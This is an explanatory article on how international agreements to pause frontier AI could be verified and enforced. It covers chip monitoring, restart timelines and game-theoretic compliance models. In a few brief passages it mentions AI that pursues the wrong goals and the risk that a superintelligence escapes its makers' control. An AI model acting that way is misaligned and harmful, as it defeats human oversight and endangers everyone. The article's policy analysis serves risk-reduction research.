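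Other methods are further from use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could check it later. It would not record work that stayed inside. Controls on the chips could report or block forbidden work, but Scher and colleagues describe such remote checks as being at an early stage. Owners could also refuse to install the necessary software, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to know where every chip is.

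Inspecting AI also carries the familiar risk of spying. Daley says inspectors might ask for data on chip inventories, connections, usage and network traffic, which could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. If states restricted access to prevent this, he expects opponents of the agreement to use the remaining doubt about compliance to demand stricter monitoring. Some of their objections would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to kill the agreement.

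### Research that needs only a few chips

Research is the hardest activity to detect from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make the team easier to find.

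People may therefore be a better source of evidence than hardware. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for a verification body to monitor. His 28 suggested methods include interviews, international search warrants and permanent auditors inside AI companies. He also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also use capability tests to look for signs of secret research, such as unexplained improvements in models, rather than to prove compliance.

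Automation may weaken these methods. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project employs fewer people who might reveal it, and copies of a small model can run on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than most people would tolerate being monitored themselves.

### How efficiency gains shorten a restart

The simplest way for a state to restart is to expel the inspectors and load its training software onto chips that have been running permitted models. It may not have to start from scratch, because developers save copies of a model during training. If a 9.5-month run was 80 percent complete when the pause began, finishing it would take less than two more months.

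Better algorithms shorten the job further. Scher and colleagues estimate that training a model of a given ability has historically taken a third as many operations each year as the year before. Some of that progress came in sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

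Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100s and needs 9.5 months to train a decisive model. Its advantage is secure once the model is ready, and its rival needs three months to respond. The table shows how one year of algorithmic progress would change the detection rate needed to deter this state, whose temptation is 0.69. The factor of three is a historical estimate, and the other rates of progress are illustrations.

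| Yearly efficiency gain | Training time a year later | Response window | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months | 6.5 months | 0.11 |
| 1.5 times | 6.3 months | 3.3 months | 0.21 |
| 3 times | 3.2 months | 0.2 months | about 4 |
| 10 times | 1 month | none | no rate is enough |

At the historical rate, inspectors would have an average of nine months to find the site in the first year but about a week in the second. The site can also shrink, because after about two years 10,000 chips could do the same job in the original 9.5 months, and after about four years 1,000 could. Gan's model shows that growth in the number of chips also shortens the time inspectors have.

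This is the strongest argument for restricting research as well as chips, even though research is much harder to monitor. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how seriously governments enforce the ban. Even a partly effective ban could help, because inspectors are far better off with a gain of 1.5 times a year than with a gain of three times.

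### Destroying, centralising or monitoring the chips

How an agreement handles existing chips can also slow a restart. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. The table is based on these figures and an estimate from Scher and colleagues of how long it would take to rebuild the chip industry. Its other times are rough illustrations. All the times exclude training.

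| What happens to the chips | What a state must do to restart | Time before training can begin |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in use under monitoring | Expel the inspectors | Days |
| They sit switched off in a few monitored sites at home | Seize the sites and restore power | Days or weeks |
| They sit abroad, or the rival can disable them | Get new chips and build new data centres | 4 to 12 months, plus any wait for chips |
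| The parties destroy them but keep the chip factories | Make or buy new chips | Months or years, depending on output |
| The parties destroy the chips and the supply chain | Rebuild the chip industry | A decade or more |

Centralising chips makes them easier to watch and lets the authorities cut the power from one place, but it delays a restart very little if the host government can seize the site. Plan A proposes two ways to address this for newly built data centres. Each rival could hold an off switch for the other's chips, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where either could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's home territory. The MIRI draft lets chips remain in use in monitored facilities, to preserve the benefits of existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes a quick breakout possible, and rely on strong verification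 and a willingness to enforce the rules.

Destroying chips is not always safer than keeping them. If both rivals destroy their chips and restart equally slowly, the response window does not grow, because equal rebuild times cancel out, as they do with weapons. Hidden chips, like hidden warheads, can make the window much shorter. Suppose a state that has destroyed its chips needs one month to decide to restart and 12 more to do so, while a cheater needs a six-month lead and has secretly kept enough chips to restart in one month. The window is then 1 + 6 − 13 = −6 months.

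That calculation treats AI as an advantage in a contest between states. Scher and colleagues fear the technology whoever builds it, so the victim cannot restore safety by restarting its own programme. It has to stop the cheater, through sanctions or stronger measures, before the dangerous model exists. If that takes eight months, inspectors have no time to detect a one-month restart, four months to detect a 12-month restart, and more than nine years to detect a ten-year restart. People who disagree about whether to destroy chips may therefore disagree mainly about whether the danger is a rival's advantage or the technology itself.

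Timing matters even more for AI than for most weapons because a state can copy a finished model. Inspectors who arrive after training can seize the data centre but cannot be sure they have found every copy. Daley concludes that detection then comes too late to serve as a warning, and wants checks during training, with penalties agreed in advance.

### Ending a pause by agreement

A pause can also end legally. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only include rules for how a single state can leave. He recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but if developers expect the limits to lapse, they can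 spend the last months preparing to race.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the four months on the fastest data-centre construction, in a scenario where a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. The notice period also protects the parties from each other. If a state needs three months to restart and its rival gives four months' notice and complies until the end, the rival gains no lead. That protection disappears if the rival restarts in secret during the notice period, so inspections have to continue until the last day.

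MIRI's draft agreement would last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps for decades, rather than expire on a set date. It suggests conditions for ending the agreement, such as years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe. Such conditions fit the agreement's purpose better than a fixed term, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether they had been met.

### Would the United States and China agree?

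CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) gives two reasons to be sceptical of AI arms control, and both still matter. AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, and states rarely give up anything that promises a decisive military advantage. But it also found that arms control is more feasible when the rules are clear, states can verify compliance and few countries have to agree. A limit on large chip clusters would meet all three conditions better than a ban on military AI.

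Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up, unless the two enforced the pause worldwide. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Plan A's supporters want both governments to change course, but Semafor reported that the proposal had already drawn criticism from people who reject the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity.

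Daley doubts that verification can create a common interest where none exists. A leading state that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to let a rival monitor it. If neither side is sure that a lead would last, both may value early warning of what the other is doing. He thinks this could support an agreement to declare training runs even while the race continues. He suggests that laboratories and governments test monitoring systems together before they negotiate limits. Scientists did the same for the nuclear test ban, but that took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

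## Formal models of an AI agreement

In the compliance condition, the response window stays the same throughout the agreement. During a pause in AI development it would probably shrink, because companies could keep installing chips. A state that began to cheat in the third year would have far more computing power than one that began in the first month, and would overtake its rival in less time. Gan added this effect to the condition and calculated how long two states could maintain an agreement.

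Gan wants to test Plan A, a proposal that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race; without their intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

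### How a follower catches a paused leader

Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower does its own research and also picks up methods that the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

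(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where G is the gap, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower initially gains 16.6 points a month, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. After six months, 31 points remain. Catching up takes twelve months in total, compared with six at the initial rate.

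These numbers roughly match the example, in which the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose both figures to fit estimates by the AI Futures Project. Gan inferred from them, but did not measure, that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. Since four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, the follower's own research doubles in speed every year. In the illustration, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. Gan's fuller calculation, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

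Better protection of its secrets would give the leader more time. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for export controls on chips, lengthens it only to 13.3 months.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan treats a breakout by the follower as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, and assumes the leader can respond immediately. The response window therefore equals the time the follower needs to catch up.

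The payoffs come from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each state and control of the technology is worth 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

- mutual compliance: C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- unanswered breakout: T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
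- renewed race: R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- complying while the rival breaks out: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The temptation to cheat is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Each 0.01 of monthly detection rate lowers each state's payoff by 0.27. Each state gains 1.5 by cooperating, so the states will accept a detection rate of at most 0.0556 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

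| Month of the pause | Response window | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as on the first day, so governments that judged the agreement's safety by comparing their best models would see no change.

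The agreement also protects its members poorly while it lasts. Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. Even if the states spent everything they gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start, that chance would rise only to 49 percent. To keep the risk of a successful breakout to 5 percent, they would need a detection rate of 0.25 a month, about four and a half times the highest rate they are willing to pay for.

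### What moves the date

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
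| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| The two are equal, and 12 months' worth of progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the date depends on the pause's planned length of 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

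Agreements are harder between states with similar computing power, because the follower relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the states will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin, since the critical window would be only 3.45 months.

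If the two states are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If it is the progress a state makes in the first 12 months of unrestricted development, the window starts at 12 months but falls to 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. In the earlier weapons examples, equal rebuild speeds cancelled out and the window stayed constant. Here it shrinks because more chips let the cheater make the same progress in less time. If six months' worth of progress is decisive, the window is below 6.89 months from the start and no agreement is possible.

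Unequal prospects can also shorten an agreement. A follower that expects to win only 45 percent of control in a race also gets a smaller share while the agreement holds, so it gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out. If it expects 55 percent, the agreement can last until month 25.7.

Safety research can extend the agreement by making compliance more valuable. Gan considers a clause that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. The research would be verified along with the pause, and the clause would bind only while both states comply. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut in the payoff model lowers the risk under compliance from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. That reduces the temptation and increases what the states will pay for monitoring, so a window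 of 5.44 months is enough. The clause still extends the agreement if verifying the research raises the price of monitoring by less than 27 percent.

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, far beyond the last date in the table. Extending Gan's calculation to the end of the fourth year shrinks the window to about two months, and monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what the example assumes. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's example pauses AI at an earlier stage than Plan A does, when AI can automate machine learning engineering but does not yet match the best human experts.

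The parties could also limit the chips themselves. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given. If an agreement halted that growth, the catch-up time in this model would stop falling, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

### When restarting is too dangerous to threaten

The payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race. Gan's other numbers come from a scenario in which the risk is 80 percent if a race starts immediately and 2.3 percent if it starts after a 36-month pause. At those risk levels, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first.

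Suppose the leader catches the follower cheating on the first day. By restarting, the leader could win back half of the control, worth 2, but it would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving. The expected gain is 0.4, less than the 0.6 it would lose by restarting instead of staying paused. The leader is better off waiting and letting the follower win, so no amount of monitoring will deter cheating.

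Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race less deadly. By month 6.1 the leader would be willing to restart, so the agreement can deter cheating. But the window keeps shrinking, and from month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. The two states would therefore have to get through the first six months without a credible threat to restart, and the threat would then work for just over four months.

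If a race carried a milder risk of 28 percent, the threat would be credible immediately, but the states would have less to gain by avoiding a race. The agreement would hold for only 0.1 months at the original price of monitoring, or 5.3 months at half that price.

### Which of Gan's results to rely on

The dates are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them. Gan's study is a single-author working paper. Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, then checked the results. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and presents the dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

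The main example also derives a response window only for a breakout by the follower. For a breakout by the leader, it assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond, however long the pause has lasted. If that window also shrinks as the leader gets more chips, the agreement may end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The model has no false alarms, and it considers one review of the agreement at a time, so the states cannot build a reputation or renegotiate.

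The weakest assumption is that a breakout succeeds when the follower overtakes the paused leader. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but then it has no one to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same stage. After the scheduled restart, the leader retakes the lead and reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Overtaking the leader therefore helps the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for instance to coerce its rival.

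Estimates of how much a pause reduces risk depend on a similar assumption. If the first state to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, a 24-month pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the other programme continues, the pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

The shrinking window depends much less on these guesses. It appears whenever a cheater can use chips that states added during the pause, and doubling the time full-speed development takes barely changes the dates. Gan's result supports setting stricter detection deadlines for later years, but it is a poor basis for choosing the month a treaty should expire.

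### Hardware that reports cheating and hardware that prevents it

An agreement could also make cheating technically difficult. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how each AI chip could come with a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor could either report what the chip had been doing or block work that broke the rules.

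Both states would have to trust these devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest watching the factories and testing a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a state had doctored 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

To compare the two kinds of hardware, they use a simple model in which a state that finds its rival cheating abandons the agreement and races. Mutual compliance is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let v be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the state that cheated first wins a race that does not. Compliance is better than cheating if

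v × (1 − d) × q < 1.

If the value of winning is v = 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is d = 0.1, this holds as long as q is below 0.74. If v is 2 instead, q must be below 0.56, so a modest head start could tempt a state that values victory highly. If d then rises to one third, the limit on q rises to 0.75.

Hardware that only reports violations lets a state start cheating, but quick detection allows the rival to respond, which keeps q close to one half. Hardware that blocks violations prevents most cheating, but if a state gets around the controls, its rival's chips are still locked and q may be much higher. Suppose q is 0.6 with reporting and 0.9 for a state that has defeated the controls. With v = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.22 in the second. No state then wants to cheat under reporting, though all of them can, while any of the few states able to defeat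 the controls would want to.

How fast a cheater could unlock its chips therefore matters a lot. If it had to tamper with them by hand, it would gain an advantage slowly, but a software flaw might let it unlock huge numbers at once. If the chips needed regular rule updates that both states had to sign, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could also shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a single state extend the existing rules, though that state could then abuse this power to avoid stricter ones.

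Reporting leaves another danger, which they call compute overhang. The states would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. In Gan's model, the same accumulation of chips also makes the agreement harder to keep.

The two models differ on whether a more dangerous race makes agreements more stable. Aarne and Petrie conclude that it may, because a would-be cheater has more to fear. Gan finds that the added danger can also destroy deterrence by making the victim afraid to race. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about how bad defeat is. In Aarne and Petrie's model, losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, so a victim has nothing to lose by racing. Gan assumes that a defeated state still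 places some value on surviving, so it may prefer to give in. Gan's assumption is more realistic, and Aarne and Petrie themselves say that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

### When a secret race does not pay

All these calculations assume that a state would benefit from an undetected breakout. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is false for superintelligence. People who want the United States to race to build it assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and argue that, if it is true, racing defeats its own purpose.

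A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, its makers could lose control of a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to race only if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to be racing. Inspectors would only need to provide some reassurance, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect.

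In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would then go ahead. Verification would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, a much stricter requirement than 89 percent.

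A RAND report puts the choice between these cases into a formula. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both also pay a cost c for the extra risk. Let x be the chance that a country developing at normal speed still beats one that accelerates. Accelerating alone pays when

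(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone then gains 2 before subtracting the cost, c. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, each prefers normal development as long as the other does too, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman describe.

In a repeated version, each country also earns interim benefits until someone succeeds and the game ends. With c = 1 and a 10 percent chance of success per round, normal development must bring 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone to make cooperation stable. With a 50 percent chance, the required advantage rises to 1. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when success seems close. Threats of future punishment can help, but only if each country can tell that the other has accelerated.

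The table puts all these payoffs into the compliance condition, assuming that a cheater caught in time ends up in an even race. For Aarne and Petrie's case, it also assumes that an uncaught cheater always beats its rival unless there is a catastrophe.

| Model | C | T | R | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, main example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Aarne and Petrie, v = 1.5 and d = 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 52% |
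| Abraham and colleagues, with the invented values and c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 50% |
| The same, with c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | None |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | None |

People therefore disagree about how good verification has to be largely because they disagree about what a successful secret programme would be worth. Katzke and Futerman's view of its worth also depends on detection, since one of the three dangers they describe is that a rival finds the project and attacks it. They think a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, but add that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. A state that believed it could keep its project secret would have less reason to fear an attack, so T would rise.

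### Attacking instead of restarting

Katzke and Futerman also argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capabilities improved extremely fast. In that case, a side that discovered its rival's violation late could not catch up by restarting its own project, and might consider destroying the rival's.

Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, examines this possibility in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play usually helps cooperation, though Caro-Burnett and colleagues also found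 an exception when a winner could permanently eliminate its rival. In Root's analysis, cooperation becomes possible only when the games include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals and the spread of the technology to others.

Another RAND researcher doubts that threats to attack a rival's AI programme would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack.

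If that is right, the threat of attack has the same time limit as the threat to restart, since the victim has to find the project and act before it is finished. Attacking also requires better intelligence than restarting, because a government that restarts its own programme after a false alarm can stop again, but it cannot undo an attack on another country's data centres.
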